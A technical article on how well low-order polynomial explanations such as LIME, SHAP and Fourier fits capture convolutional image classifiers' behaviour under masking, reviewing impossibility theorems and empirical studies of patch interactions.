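The region weights are identical for the two classifiers. Users usually see an order-1 explanation as a heat map or bar chart of these weights, without the constant, so both classifiers would get the same picture. A reader would conclude that each region separately contributes 1/8 to the score. But hiding one region of the full photograph removes the whole score if the classifier needs all four regions, and has no effect if any one is enough.

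The weight of 1/8 is still the correct average effect of showing a region. Each region has eight possible backgrounds, one for each choice of which other regions are visible. Showing the region raises the score by 1 in only one of them, which is the background with the other three regions visible if the classifier needs all four, or hidden if any one is enough. *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games* (Marichal and Mathonet, 2010) shows that the best polynomial of order d preserves only such averages. It is the only polynomial of that order that has the same average effect as f for every group of up to d regions, averaged over all backgrounds.

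The predictions for the classifier that needs all four regions show where the remaining error falls.

| Regions visible | Number of masks | Network | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.19 | 0.19 | −0.06 |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | −0.06 | −0.06 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 6 | 0 | 0.06 | −0.06 | −0.06 |
| 3 | 4 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.94 |

At orders 1 and 2, the largest error is on the full photograph, as it was for the order-1 polynomial in the dog example. For the classifier that needs only one region, the largest error is on the blank image, where the order-1 polynomial predicts 0.69 and the network returns 0.

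Parity is the extreme case. The function that returns +1 when an even number of the four regions are hidden, and −1 otherwise, is the single Fourier product z₁z₂z₃z₄. The best polynomial of order 1, 2 or 3 is the constant 0, with an R² of 0. A reader would conclude from its zero weights that no region matters, although hiding or revealing any one region always flips the output. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, makes the general point that a low-order polynomial can capture almost nothing of a function that is simple from another point of view. An image classifier is unlikely to compute an exact parity. The functions that need every region in a group, or any one of them, are closer to what ReLU units and max pooling produce. A low-order polynomial captures part of their variance, but the share shrinks as the group grows.

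### When omitted terms change the retained coefficients

With uniform masks and the Fourier form, the omitted terms do not affect the coefficients kept, because each f̂(S) is an average that does not involve the other terms. This no longer holds if the coding or the weighting of the masks changes.

Take the coding first. The best order-d polynomial makes the same predictions in either coding, but its 1-and-0 coefficients depend on where the cut-off falls. A formula that Marichal and Mathonet quote from earlier work gives the values for the classifier that needs all four regions:

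| Highest order allowed | Constant | Each region | Each pair | Each triple | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3/16 | 1/8 | | | |
| 2 | 3/16 | −1/4 | 1/4 | | |
| 3 | −1/16 | 1/8 | −1/4 | 1/2 | |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The weight of a single region goes from positive to negative, back to positive and then to zero, while its Fourier coefficient stays at 1/16. The negative value at order 2 arises the same way as the lawn's negative coefficient in the dog example.

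The protection does not require uniform masks. Marichal and Mathonet treat the case in which each region stays visible independently with probability p. Rescaled products of (xᵢ − p) are then orthogonal, and R² is again a sum of squares. But the value of R² can depend heavily on p. At p = 0.9, the order-1 R² rises from 0.27 to 0.85 for the classifier that needs all four regions and falls to 0.004 for the classifier that needs any one of them. Light masking usually makes a high R² easier to get, but redundant evidence is an exception, because light masking almost never hides all of it.

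SHAP's weights do not treat the regions as independent, and they force an exact match on the full and blank images. For both four-region classifiers, the Shapley polynomial is (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄)/4. Even the constants now agree, so the explanation does not distinguish a classifier that needs every region from one that needs any single region. Over uniform masks, its mean squared error is 64/256 in both cases, which gives an R² of −3.3. The omitted terms account for 11/256 of this error, and the other 53/256 comes from distorted coefficients, mostly the constant. Correcting the constant alone would raise R² to exactly zero.

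The distortion grows with the size of the group. By the formulas of Tsai and colleagues, a product of t regions with weight 1 adds 1/t to each member's Shapley value, but 1/2^(t−1) to each member's weight in the best order-1 polynomial over uniform masks. For ten regions, these are 1/10 and 1/512. Both are correct, because the Shapley value divides up the score of this photograph, while the order-1 weight describes an average over masks that almost never show all ten regions together.

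Requiring the polynomial to match the classifier exactly on the original image alone also distorts the coefficients, even if all masks otherwise have equal weight. Every Fourier product equals 1 on the unmasked photograph. If the best polynomial with p terms misses there by m, the correction that increases the mean squared error least adds m/p to every coefficient and m²/p to that error. For the classifier that needs four regions, in a photograph with 16 superpixels, the order-1 polynomial has 17 terms and misses by 0.69. Every superpixel's coefficient therefore rises by 0.04, including those of the twelve superpixels that have no effect, and R² drops from 0.27 to −0.21. At order 2, with 137 terms and a miss of 0.31, R² drops only from 0.67 to 0.65. A region that has no effect always has a Shapley value of zero, which is an advantage of the Shapley weights over this simpler constraint.

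### Correct on part, with the rest left out

Zhang and colleagues build their criterion for a good explanation on the division between listed and omitted terms. They call the part of f made up of terms in C the readable part. The truthful gap of an explanation g is its mean squared error minus that of the best polynomial with the same terms:

truthful gap = ‖f − g‖² − min ‖f − v‖² = Σ_{S in C} (f̂(S) − ĝ(S))²,

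where ‖·‖² is the mean square over uniform masks, v ranges over all polynomials with terms in C, and ĝ(S) is the coefficient of g. An explanation is truthful if the gap is zero. It then reproduces the readable part exactly and leaves out the rest. Zhang and colleagues propose this as the most one can ask of an explanation that must stay the same for every mask, given their theorem that such an explanation cannot also be both interpretable and exact.

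The gap is useful because it isolates the error that a better fit could remove. In the four-region example, the Shapley polynomial has a gap of 53/256, and the best order-1 polynomial has a gap of zero. But Zhang and colleagues' published measurements do not follow their definition. Their appendix adds the coefficient errors and then squares the total, whereas the definition squares each error before adding. Errors of opposite sign can therefore cancel, and errors of the same sign count for too much. On ImageNet they report a gap of 2.02 for SHAP, roughly twenty times its mean squared error of about 0.10, although a gap can never exceed the mean squared error.

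Whether omitting the rest is harmless depends on the reader's question. A truthful explanation correctly gives the average effect of showing a region, with the others visible or hidden at random, however much it omits. But most people who look at an explanation of a photograph want to know something else, such as what the classifier would do if the dog's head were hidden and everything else stayed visible. For the classifier that needs all four regions, hiding one region of the full image lowers the output by 1, but the truthful order-1 explanation predicts a drop of only 1/8.

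The explanation also doesn't show what it omits, since a weight of zero can mean either that a region has no effect or that all its effects lie in terms the family excludes. For example, the constant 0 is a perfectly truthful explanation of four-region parity at order 3, with a truthful gap of zero, even though its R² is also zero. A large omission is therefore harmful if it goes unreported, and the truthful gap does not measure its size.

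The retained coefficients also do not determine the rest. *Low-Degree Fourier Threshold for Random Boolean Functions* (2026) considers functions that return +1 or −1 at random on each mask. With 16 regions, its bound implies that such a function shares every coefficient up to order 4 with at least one other function that returns only +1 or −1, except with probability below 1 in 2^25,000. This is limited evidence about real classifiers, because a trained network is not a random function and the theorem does not establish how much the two functions differ. It does show that all 2,517 coefficients up to order 4, even when correct, can fail to determine a two-valued function's output on particular masks.

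### Large errors on single masks

A polynomial can be seriously wrong on one mask even when the omitted share is tiny, because the average covers so many masks. With 16 superpixels, an error of size e on one mask adds only e²/65,536 to the mean squared error. Suppose a classifier's score is half the fraction of superpixels visible, plus a further 0.5 if all 16 are visible. The full photograph scores 1, and hiding any one superpixel lowers the score to 0.47. The best order-1 polynomial has an R² above 0.999 and an interpretation error of about 0.002. Yet it predicts 0.50 for the full photograph, half the true score, and it predicts that hiding one superpixel lowers the score by 0.03, when the true drop is 0.53.

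This example is extreme by design, but it suggests an easy remedy, which is to report the error on the unmasked photograph separately, along with the share of masks on which the explanation has a large error. Zhang and colleagues report that share, and in their ImageNet tests even order-3 Harmonica was off by 0.1 or more on about half of the masks.

One could instead choose the polynomial whose largest error is smallest. For the classifier that needs all four regions, the best such order-1 polynomial is −3/8 + (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄)/4. Its largest error is 0.375, compared with 0.69 for the least-squares polynomial. But its R² is −0.07, slightly worse than a constant, so a user has to decide whether the largest error or the average squared error matters more.

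In theoretical computer science, the order this stricter standard requires is called the approximate degree. *Linear-Size QAC0 Channels* (2025) defines it as the lowest order at which some polynomial stays within a chosen error on every input. *How Low Can Approximate Degree and Quantum Query Complexity be* (2012) proves that for any yes-or-no function that depends on all n of its inputs, this order must grow at least in proportion to log n / log log n. This bound grows so slowly that it does not by itself rule out low-order explanations with 16 superpixels. Parity is much harder to approximate. A polynomial that omits the product of all n regions must be wrong by at least 1 on some mask, which is no better than always predicting 0.

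## General theorems on explanations simpler than the model

Several theorems apply to any explanation simpler than the model it explains, polynomial or not. Most of the proofs concern exact agreement with the model or the worst-case model in a very large class. They establish much less than the claim a reader might take from the titles and abstracts, that no short explanation of a deep network can be faithful.

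### Exact agreement on every mask

Under the impossible trinity theorem of Zhang and colleagues, no explanation method can be interpretable, consistent and efficient at once. A method is interpretable if all its explanations come from a chosen set G of readable functions, consistent if it gives the same function for every mask, and efficient if the function it gives for a mask equals the network's output at that mask.

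The proof is by contradiction. Let f be a network outside G, and suppose a method gives the same readable function g for every mask and g matches f each time. Then g and f agree on all masks, so they are the same function and f belongs to G. Every method must therefore lack readability, consistency or efficiency. Shapley values are not consistent, because they must be recalculated for each masked version of the image. Harmonica is not efficient. The network itself is consistent and efficient but not readable.

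For polynomials, f lies outside G if any omitted coefficient is nonzero. The theorem therefore applies even to a network that is an order-2 polynomial plus a four-way term of weight 0.0001, although omitting that term would make no noticeable difference.

Zhang and colleagues also prove a version that counts masks. If f and g are different functions, then

(share of masks on which they differ) × (number of Fourier coefficients in which they differ) ≥ 1.

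This holds because a function that is non-zero on only a few masks needs many Fourier terms. If g is wrong on just one of 65,536 masks, all 65,536 coefficients differ. A truthful explanation that omits m non-zero coefficients must be wrong on at least 1/m of the masks, where an error of any size counts. For the classifier that needs all four regions, the order-2 polynomial omits five coefficients, so it must be wrong on at least a fifth of the masks (it is in fact wrong on all of them). For a real network the bound is very weak. With 16 superpixels, an order-3 polynomial omits 64,839 coefficients, and if none of them is zero, the theorem guarantees errors on only two masks.

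*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) replaces the set of readable functions with a limit on program length. The Kolmogorov complexity K(f) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes f. Changing the programming language changes K(f) by at most a constant. Rao's complexity gap theorem is that any explanation g with K(g) smaller than K(f) by more than a constant must differ from f on at least one input. If g agreed with f everywhere, the shortest program for g would also compute f, so K(f) could not exceed K(g).

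A table of 65,536 outputs at 32 bits each takes about 2.1 million bits, while the 137 coefficients of an order-2 polynomial take 4,384. At most 2^4,384 of the 2^2,097,152 possible tables can therefore match such a polynomial exactly. But under the theorem, missing an exact match by a rounding error in one entry counts the same as a complete failure. Rao also derives a minimum for the worst-case error, which is the smallest possible distance between a correct output and a different one. This minimum is one wrong answer somewhere for a yes-or-no classifier, and zero for a score that can take any real value.

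Rao considers a function that gives a random yes or no on each of 2ⁿ inputs and argues that, almost certainly, every explanation shorter than roughly 2ⁿ bits errs on at least a quarter of them. A fixed explanation has a chance of at most e^(−2ⁿ/8) of being right on more than three quarters of the inputs, and there are fewer than 2^(k+1) explanations of up to k bits. The product of these two bounds is small only if k is below about 0.18 × 2ⁿ, so the claimed range is too wide. For example, a program that stores 60% of the answers and guesses "no" for the rest is well inside that range but errs on only about 20% of inputs. The corrected limit for 16 regions is about 11,800 bits, which still rules out a thresholded order-2 polynomial. Like the earlier theorem on random functions, this result has little bearing on a trained network.

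Program length is also a poor guide to whether a polynomial will work. A one-line program can compute the parity of 16 regions, so the complexity gap theorem allows a very short exact explanation of this function, but no polynomial of order below 16 can explain it.

Rao also considers functions of continuous inputs whose output changes by at most L per unit of distance. One can approximate such a function by cutting the input space into small cubes and storing one value per cube. To keep the error below δ, the number of cubes must grow roughly as (L/δ)ᵈ for d inputs, which is exponential in d. This count applies only to this method, and a particular function may have a far shorter explanation. Rao also states a lower bound for every such function, but a constant function is a counterexample because a single number explains it exactly. Rao suggests that some proposed regulations require the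 mathematically impossible, but the gap theorem therefore supports this only for a rule that requires zero error.

### Several explanations, or one tree

A user who doesn't insist on a single function can have smaller errors. Suppose we divide the masks into groups and give each group i its own readable function gᵢ. Let ḡ be the average of these functions and g† the best single readable function. The trade-off theorem of Zhang and colleagues is then

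Σ ‖f − gᵢ‖ᵢ + Σ ‖gᵢ − ḡ‖ᵢ ≥ ‖f − g†‖,

where ‖·‖ is the root mean square over all masks, and ‖·‖ᵢ is the same quantity with the masks outside group i counted as zero. The first sum is the total error, and the second measures how much the explanations disagree. Within each group, the distance from f to ḡ cannot exceed the distance from f to gᵢ plus the distance from gᵢ to ḡ. Adding up the groups gives at least the overall distance from f to ḡ, which cannot be smaller than the distance to g†.

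That last step assumes that ḡ is readable too. The average of several order-2 polynomials has order at most 2, so the assumption holds for a family limited only by order. It can fail for a family limited to 50 terms, since the average of nine such polynomials may have as many as 450 terms.

The inconsistency in the inequality can be harmless, as it is for the classifier that needs all four regions. If the constant 1 explains the full photograph and the constant 0 explains every other mask, the total error is zero and the inconsistency is 0.61, while the best single order-1 polynomial has an error of 0.21. The inconsistency does no harm because the rule "1 if everything is visible, otherwise 0" is short and complete. The user needs to be able to see which explanation applies when, and Harmonica-anchor, a variant from the same paper, makes this difficult. It picks k masks at random as anchors,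 assigns each sampled mask to the nearest anchor and fits a separate polynomial around each one. The error on ImageNet images fell as k grew, but the user has to compare k polynomials and work out which random anchor is closest.

A decision tree makes the switching rule explicit. Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, study how deep a tree has to be to imitate a yes-or-no classifier when each step asks one question from a fixed list. They prove that exactly one of three things is true:

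1. For some distribution of inputs, no tree gets arbitrarily close to the classifier.
2. Trees get arbitrarily close under every distribution, but no formula in the accuracy alone limits the depth they need.
3. One fixed depth is enough for every distribution and every accuracy.

The theorem assumes that the questions have finite VC dimension, meaning that there is a limit to how many points they can label in every possible way. Approximating a disc with straight cuts illustrates the three cases. Vertical cuts alone can never separate points on the same vertical line. Cuts in any direction can approximate the disc as closely as desired, but they need more depth as the inputs concentrate near the edge. If an empty margin surrounds the disc, a polygon can be drawn around the disc within the margin, so a fixed depth is enough. Surprisingly, there is no case between the second and third, such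 as one where depth has to grow slowly with accuracy.

The proof has two cases, depending on whether trees of some depth d can beat coin tossing by a fixed margin under every distribution. If they can't, then for every depth there is a distribution under which trees of that depth fail, and mixing these distributions with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on gives a single distribution under which any proposed formula fails. If they can, then for any finite sample, von Neumann's minimax theorem gives a way to pick such trees at random so that they are right more than half the time at each point. A majority vote of a fixed number r of these trees is right on the whole sample, and a single tree of depth r × d can compute the vote. Standard sampling results extend this from a suitable sample to the full distribution.

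Masks of a photograph always fall under the third case, because a tree that tests each of n regions in turn is exact at depth n. The theorem does not establish whether a much smaller depth would be enough. Bressan and colleagues also show that if trees of depth d beat guessing by γ under every distribution, then a depth of (d/2γ²) · log(1/2ε) is enough to bring the error down to ε. With d = 2, γ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, that depth is in the hundreds, while a photograph may have only 16 superpixels.

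Requiring accuracy under every distribution is demanding. For the AND of ten regions, always answering no is almost always right over uniform masks. But another distribution puts half its weight on the full photograph and divides the rest equally among the ten masks that each hide one region. A tree that checks only five regions before accepting the full photograph also accepts the five masks that hide an unchecked region, so it errs on at least 25% of the weight, and a tree must check all ten regions to be exact.

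Depth is a crude measure, however, because each of these functions of ten regions needs a tree of depth ten to represent it exactly, while the number of leaves (the tree's possible end points) varies greatly. The last column gives the R² of the best order-2 polynomial over uniform masks.

| Function of ten regions | Leaves in the smallest exact tree | R² at order 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 if all are visible, else 0 | 11 | 0.05 |
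| 1 if at least one is visible, else 0 | 11 | 0.05 |
| +1 if an even number are hidden, else −1 | 1,024 | 0 |
| Share of the regions that are visible | 1,024 | 1 |

A function can thus be simple to express as a tree but hard to express as a low-order polynomial, or the reverse, so a theorem about one family may not apply to the other. The conversion from trees to polynomials that ProxySPEX uses is one useful link between them. If a tree of depth 3 disagrees with a yes-or-no classifier on 2% of masks, some order-3 polynomial has a mean squared error of at most 0.02 on the same masks.

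### Additive scores for a sum of two products

You, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *Sum-of-Parts*, prove a bound that applies directly to order-1 polynomials. They study self-attributing networks, whose output is by design a weighted sum of contributions from groups of features. In the simplest kind, each group is a single feature. If feature i contributes αᵢ, the insertion error for a set S of visible features is

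|f(S) − f(∅) − Σ αᵢ|,

with the sum taken over the features in S. This is the gap between the target function f and an order-1 polynomial that is exact on the blank input, so the bound applies equally to LIME or SHAP explanations with that constant.

You et al. use a sum of two products as their target. They divide the features into three equal groups, and the first product uses groups 1 and 2 while the second uses groups 2 and 3. Finding the α that minimises the total insertion error over all subsets is a linear program, and any feasible solution to its companion problem, the dual, gives a lower bound on the minimum error. The bounds they computed numerically grow exponentially with the number of features, and they concluded that per-feature models can't represent even simple polynomials.

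The total error grows exponentially, but so does the number of subsets it is summed over. With 15 features there are 32,768 subsets, and each product equals 1 on only 32 of them. Setting every αᵢ to zero therefore gives a total error of 64, or 0.002 per subset, and this average shrinks as features are added. Their conclusion is still right in relative terms, because the best order-1 polynomial for this function has an R² of only 0.014 over uniform masks, and that also falls as the products get longer.

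The positive half of their theory is more useful. You and colleagues prove that m groups are enough to bring the insertion error to zero for any polynomial with m terms. A group that contributes only when all its members are visible is a Möbius term, so for insertion this is a Möbius form with few terms, which can be of high order. Two terms reproduce the 15-feature example exactly. Finding the right groups is the hard part. Their system learns up to 20 groups for each input and trains a new weighting to predict the label, so its accuracy doesn't measure how closely the groups follow the original network.

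### What a user can learn from an explanation

An explanation that only repeats the model's prediction is perfectly faithful, but nobody learns anything from it. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, therefore ask whether an explanation narrows down what the model could be.

They start from a class of functions that the model might belong to. A user who has seen the prediction at an input x₀ can discard every function that gives a different prediction there. The explanation lets the user discard more. It is informative if the functions that remain have a strictly lower Rademacher complexity than before. For a set 𝓕 of functions, this complexity is

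R(𝓕) = E [ max over g in 𝓕 of (1/N) Σ σⱼ g(xⱼ) ],

where the xⱼ are N random inputs and each σⱼ is +1 or −1 by a coin toss. It measures how well the set can fit random labels. If the remaining functions fit them as well as before, the explanation has put no effective limit on the model's behaviour at other inputs.

By this standard, gradients are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function with outputs between −1 and 1. We can alter whichever function best fits the random labels in a tiny neighbourhood of x₀ so that it has the required gradient there. The random inputs almost surely lie outside a small enough neighbourhood, so the fit is unchanged. The result also holds for the class of all polynomials, with no limit on their degree.

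SHAP can also be uninformative, even though it draws on a much larger part of the input space. The version that Günther and colleagues analyse replaces missing features with random draws from the data, so its values at x₀ depend on the model's overall average and on its outputs at inputs that share at least one feature value with x₀. A decision tree of unlimited depth can fit the random labels with leaves small enough to avoid all those inputs, and still produce any required SHAP values. The same is true of sums of single-feature functions built from deep trees, so SHAP can be uninformative about these sums even though it recovers each feature's contribution at x₀ exactly.

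Restricting the class, or adding a guarantee about a whole region, makes the explanations informative again.

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the model is |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any differentiable function, or a polynomial of any degree | a polynomial with limits on its degree and coefficients, or a function whose gradient is bounded and changes slowly |
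| SHAP values | a decision tree of any depth | a tree of limited depth |
| Rule that most inputs in a box share x₀'s label | a decision tree of any depth | a tree of limited depth |
| The same rule with no exceptions | | a decision tree of any depth |

The negative proofs need continuous inputs, so that a random sample can miss a tiny region or a thin slice, and therefore do not carry over to the masks of one photograph. For these masks, the Shapley values add up to the output on the full image minus the output on the blank one. The user already knows the output on the full image and can therefore work out the output on the blank one. A random sample of masks has some chance of containing the blank image, where functions consistent with the Shapley values can no longer fit whichever label is assigned. Shapley values are therefore informative about the masked-output function of any network,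 however complex, if its outputs range between −1 and 1. But this argument determines the output on only one mask out of 65,536. Günther and colleagues acknowledge that their definition does not measure how much an explanation reveals, or settle how simple a function has to be.

A polynomial with a measured error over a stated set of masks is more like the rule in the table than like a bare gradient, because it limits the network's outputs across the whole set. But this limit applies to only one photograph. An auditor who wants to know how the network treats other photographs faces the problem Günther and colleagues describe. Their doubts about using such explanations for audits under the EU's AI Act are better founded than their paper's sweeping title.

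### Why trained networks remain an open case

None of these theorems rules out a network whose masked outputs lie very close to a short polynomial, and several of the papers explicitly allow for one. Zhang and colleagues note that error and inconsistency can both be low if f is close to a readable function. Rao argues that an explanation restricted to the relevant region can be much simpler than one for all inputs. Günther and colleagues cite image classifiers that combine high accuracy with low curvature, the kind of smoothness that makes gradients informative.

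This reply to the theorems is sound, but it remains only a possibility until someone measures it, and it depends on which masks matter to the user. With 16 superpixels, evaluating every mask shows whether it holds for a given photograph, fill-in and class score. With more regions, the evidence has to come from sampled masks and from what is known about how convolutional networks combine distant parts of an image.

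## How strongly convolutional networks combine image patches

A convolutional network can respond to combinations of distant regions, but classifying photographs may not require many of them. Brendel and Bethge (2019) tested this in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* with BagNet, a variant of the fifty-layer network ResNet-50. They replaced many of its 3×3 convolutions with 1×1 convolutions, so that each unit in the last convolutional layer depends on only a small square of the image, 9, 17 or 33 pixels on a side. BagNet gives every square a score for each class and averages these scores over the image to get the logits, so the arrangement of the squares doesn't affect the result.

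This was enough for good results on ImageNet, the standard benchmark for classifying photographs. With 17-pixel squares, BagNet put the correct class among its top five guesses for 80.5% of images, about the same as AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012. With 33-pixel squares, it reached 87.6%.

BagNet adds up evidence from different squares, but it can combine everything inside a square in any way, so its masked-output function can have an order well above 1. If we cut a 224×224-pixel image into 16×16-pixel patches, every 33-pixel square touches a 3×3 block of patches, and the polynomial for a logit can have terms of order up to 9. Each term must fit inside one of 144 such blocks, which leaves at most 73,728 of the 2¹⁹⁶ possible terms. With 17-pixel squares, the blocks are 2×2 and the highest possible order is 4. Locality rules out nearly all possible terms but does not limit the order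 to 2 or 3.

### How closely standard networks resemble BagNet

Brendel and Bethge compared BagNet with VGG-16, an older sixteen-layer network, and with deeper networks such as ResNet-152. On whole images, BagNet's logits correlated with VGG-16's at 0.70 when BagNet used squares 9 pixels wide, 0.79 at 17 pixels and 0.88 at 33 pixels.

Another of their tests is more directly relevant to polynomials. They divided each image into a grid of squares and replaced every second square in every second row with its average colour, first one at a time and then all at once, which hid about a quarter of the image. If distant parts of the image don't interact, the drop in the logit from hiding all the squares equals the sum of the drops from hiding each one. In VGG-16, the two quantities correlated strongly once the squares were more than about 30 pixels apart. The correlation was weaker in deeper and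 more accurate networks.

However, a strong correlation does not mean that the effects add up. If hiding all the squares together always lowered the score by twice the sum of the separate drops, the correlation would be perfect, but an order-1 polynomial built from the separate drops would predict only half of each joint drop. Redundant evidence leads to this kind of underestimate, since the score may not fall until every copy of the evidence is hidden.

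Deeper networks were also less affected by missing patches. Brendel and Bethge hid the 100 patches of 8×8 pixels that BagNet-17 scored highest for the predicted class, which together made up 13% of the image. The average probability of that class fell to 0.15 in VGG-16, 0.26 in ResNet-50 and 0.37 in ResNet-152. They concluded that many ImageNet networks, VGG-16 most of all, classify images at least partly in a similar way to BagNet.

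### The joint effect of two patches

The additivity test always left about three quarters of the image visible. The way two patches work together may change when more or less of the rest is visible, and a polynomial of order 2 cannot represent such a change. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering and Explaining the Representation Bottleneck of DNNs*, measured it directly. For patches i and j and a set S of other visible patches, called the context, the joint effect is

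Δ(i, j, S) = f(S with i and j) − f(S with i) − f(S with j) + f(S).

The multi-order interaction I⁽ᵐ⁾(i, j) is the average of Δ(i, j, S) over all contexts of exactly m patches. Deng and colleagues call m the order of the interaction, which can be confusing because m is unrelated to the order of a polynomial. For example, a single product of two patches has a non-zero interaction at every m, including m = 100.

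The Möbius form connects the two ideas. In Δ(i, j, S), every term that lacks i or j cancels, which leaves

Δ(i, j, S) = Σ F(T with i and j), summed over all subgroups T of S.

If f has order 2, the only term left is F({i, j}), so the joint effect is the same in every context. A product of i, j and t other patches contributes only when the context contains all t of them. The fraction of contexts of size m that contain all t is a polynomial in m of degree t. The curve of I⁽ᵐ⁾ against m is therefore flat if f has order 2, at most linear if it has order 3, and at most quadratic if it has order 4. If I⁽ᵐ⁾ varies with m, f must have terms above order 2.

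The table gives the joint effect for some functions of four regions. By symmetry, it is the same for every pair.

| Score | No other region visible | One other | Both others | Polynomial order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of visible pairs | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 if all four are visible, else 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 1 if at least one is visible, else 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 1 if at least one is visible, 2 if all four are | −1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
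| +1 if an even number are hidden, else −1 | 4 | −4 | 4 | 4 |

Deng and colleagues summarise a network by its interaction strength at each m, the average absolute value of I⁽ᵐ⁾(i, j) over pairs and images. Taking the absolute value discards the sign, so constant strength across m does not guarantee that a polynomial of order 2 will fit. Parity, in the last row, has the same strength at every m, but its order is 4.

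### Strong at the extremes, weak in between

For their image experiments, Deng and colleagues used AlexNet, VGG-16 and four ResNets, trained on ImageNet or a smaller dataset (CIFAR-10 or Tiny-ImageNet). They split each image into 16×16 patches and filled hidden patches with the average pixel value. The output was the log-odds of the correct class, log(p/(1 − p)). For each of 50 correctly classified images per dataset, they sampled 200 pairs of patches, 13 values of m, and 100 contexts for each pair and value. Each context required four outputs, so an image could take up to about a million runs of the network.

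The strength followed a U-shape. It was usually high when m was below a tenth of the patches or above nine tenths, and low when about half were visible. In *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) report the same shape, which they call the interaction bottleneck, in GoogLeNet, another convolutional network, in five vision transformers, and in models of text, tables and three-dimensional shapes. The U-shape appeared by the tenth pass through the training data and persisted until training ended.

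Because the strength varies with m, these networks must have terms above order 2, but it is harder to tell how far above. The fourth function in the table is a polynomial of order 3, and its strengths of 1, 0 and 1 form a perfect U. Even so, the best polynomial of order 2 fits this function with an R² of only 0.5 over uniform masks.

The weak interactions measured in half-visible images are also compatible with strong individual interactions and a polynomial full of middle-order terms. Deng and colleagues average the joint effect over contexts before taking its absolute value, so large effects of opposite sign cancel. Nothing can cancel when the context is empty or complete, because there is only one context of each kind, but there are many in between. A function that returned an independent random score for each mask would therefore also show a U-shape, with strength proportional to 1 divided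 by the square root of the number of contexts. With 16 regions, its strength at m = 7 would be about 1/59 of its strength at either end, yet about 79% of its variance would lie in polynomial terms of orders 6 to 10 and only 0.2% in orders 1 and 2.

Squaring the joint effects before averaging them would avoid the cancellation. Over uniform masks, the average of Δ is 4 times the pair's own Fourier coefficient, while the average of Δ² is 16 times the sum of the squared coefficients of all groups that contain the pair. Squaring the first average and dividing by the second gives the share of the pair's joint behaviour that a polynomial of order 2 can capture. This share is 1/4 for the function that needs all four regions and zero for parity.

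The importance of the ends of the U depends on which masks are used. In an image cut into 256 patches, almost all uniform masks keep between 96 and 160 of them. Contexts with less than a tenth or more than nine tenths of the patches almost never occur, so strong interactions there barely affect R² over uniform masks. But they strongly affect Shapley values, which give more weight to nearly blank and nearly complete images. They also strongly affect how the classifier's output changes when a user hides two patches of an otherwise complete photograph.

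The result is also consistent with BagNet. Deng and colleagues sampled only pairs of patches within two patches of each other, because networks usually combine neighbours more strongly. On ImageNet images, that distance is roughly 30 pixels, which fits within a single BagNet-33 square. The U-shape is evidence about how neighbouring patches interact in different surroundings, but it gives little information about how distant patches interact.

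### The proposed explanation

Deng and colleagues attribute the U-shape to how networks learn. At each training step, the network changes its weights in proportion to the gradient of the output. They split this change into one part for each pair of patches and each m. The part for a given m averages the gradients of Δ(i, j, S) over all contexts of that size. If the gradients in different contexts are independent and average zero, this average shrinks as the number of contexts grows. The typical size of the part is then proportional to

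(n − m − 1) / √(number of ways to choose m patches from n − 2).

The learning signal is therefore weak for middle-sized contexts. But the formula does not fit the measurements if n is the actual number of patches. With n = 256, the predicted signal at the middle is about 10⁻³⁸ of the signal at m = 0. To match the measured curves, Deng and colleagues replace n with a much smaller number n′, arguing that a network's internal features are highly redundant. The close match is less impressive because n′ is a free parameter.

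The predicted curve is also lopsided. With n′ = 10, the signal falls from 1 at m = 0 to 0.31 at m = 1 and 0.06 at m = 5, then rises only to 0.11 at m = 8. If the measured curves fall this steeply at the start, order 3 is not enough, because at order 3 each pair's curve is a straight line. A line that falls this quickly would soon drop far below zero, and its absolute value would be large again.

The formula is the same as the one for random scores except for the factor n − m − 1, so the U-shape may come partly from how the measure averages over contexts. Averaging can't be the only cause, because Deng and colleagues changed the curve by changing the training.

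### Training networks to combine patches differently

To do so, they added a term to the training loss based on two masked copies of each image. The first copy keeps a share r₁ of the patches, and the second keeps those patches and some others, up to a share r₂. The signal is

Δu = f(second copy) − (r₂/r₁) · f(first copy).

One version of the loss rewards the network for classifying correctly from Δu alone. The other rewards it for making Δu useless for classification.

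Although Deng and colleagues define the target by context size, the loss also acts on polynomial order. A product of k patches survives random masking with probability about r₁ᵏ in the first copy and r₂ᵏ in the second, so on average it enters Δu with weight r₂ᵏ − r₂r₁ᵏ⁻¹. With r₁ = 0.7 and r₂ = 1, the weight is 0 for single patches, 0.3 for pairs and 0.96 for products of ten, so making Δu useless discourages high-order terms. With r₁ = 0 and r₂ = 0.5, Deng and colleagues instead subtract the output on the blank image. The weights are then 0.5, 0.25 and 0.001, so the same loss discourages low-order terms.

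The table shows VGG-16's accuracies from the 2021 paper and its losses from the 2025 paper. The gap is the loss on test images minus the loss on training images.

| Training discourages | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, Tiny-ImageNet | Training loss and gap, CIFAR-10 | Training loss and gap, Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| large contexts | 90.0% | 55.6% | 0.059, 0.396 | 0.226, 1.75 |
| nothing (normal training) | 90.5% | 56.2% | 0.002, 0.507 | 0.006, 2.98 |
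| small contexts | 90.8% | 55.4% | 0.002, 0.614 | 0.011, 3.35 |

Across AlexNet, VGG-16 and VGG-19, every modified network's accuracy was within 2.7 percentage points of its normally trained counterpart's. Networks with similar accuracy can therefore combine patches in very different ways, so accuracy doesn't show whether a low-order polynomial will approximate a network closely.

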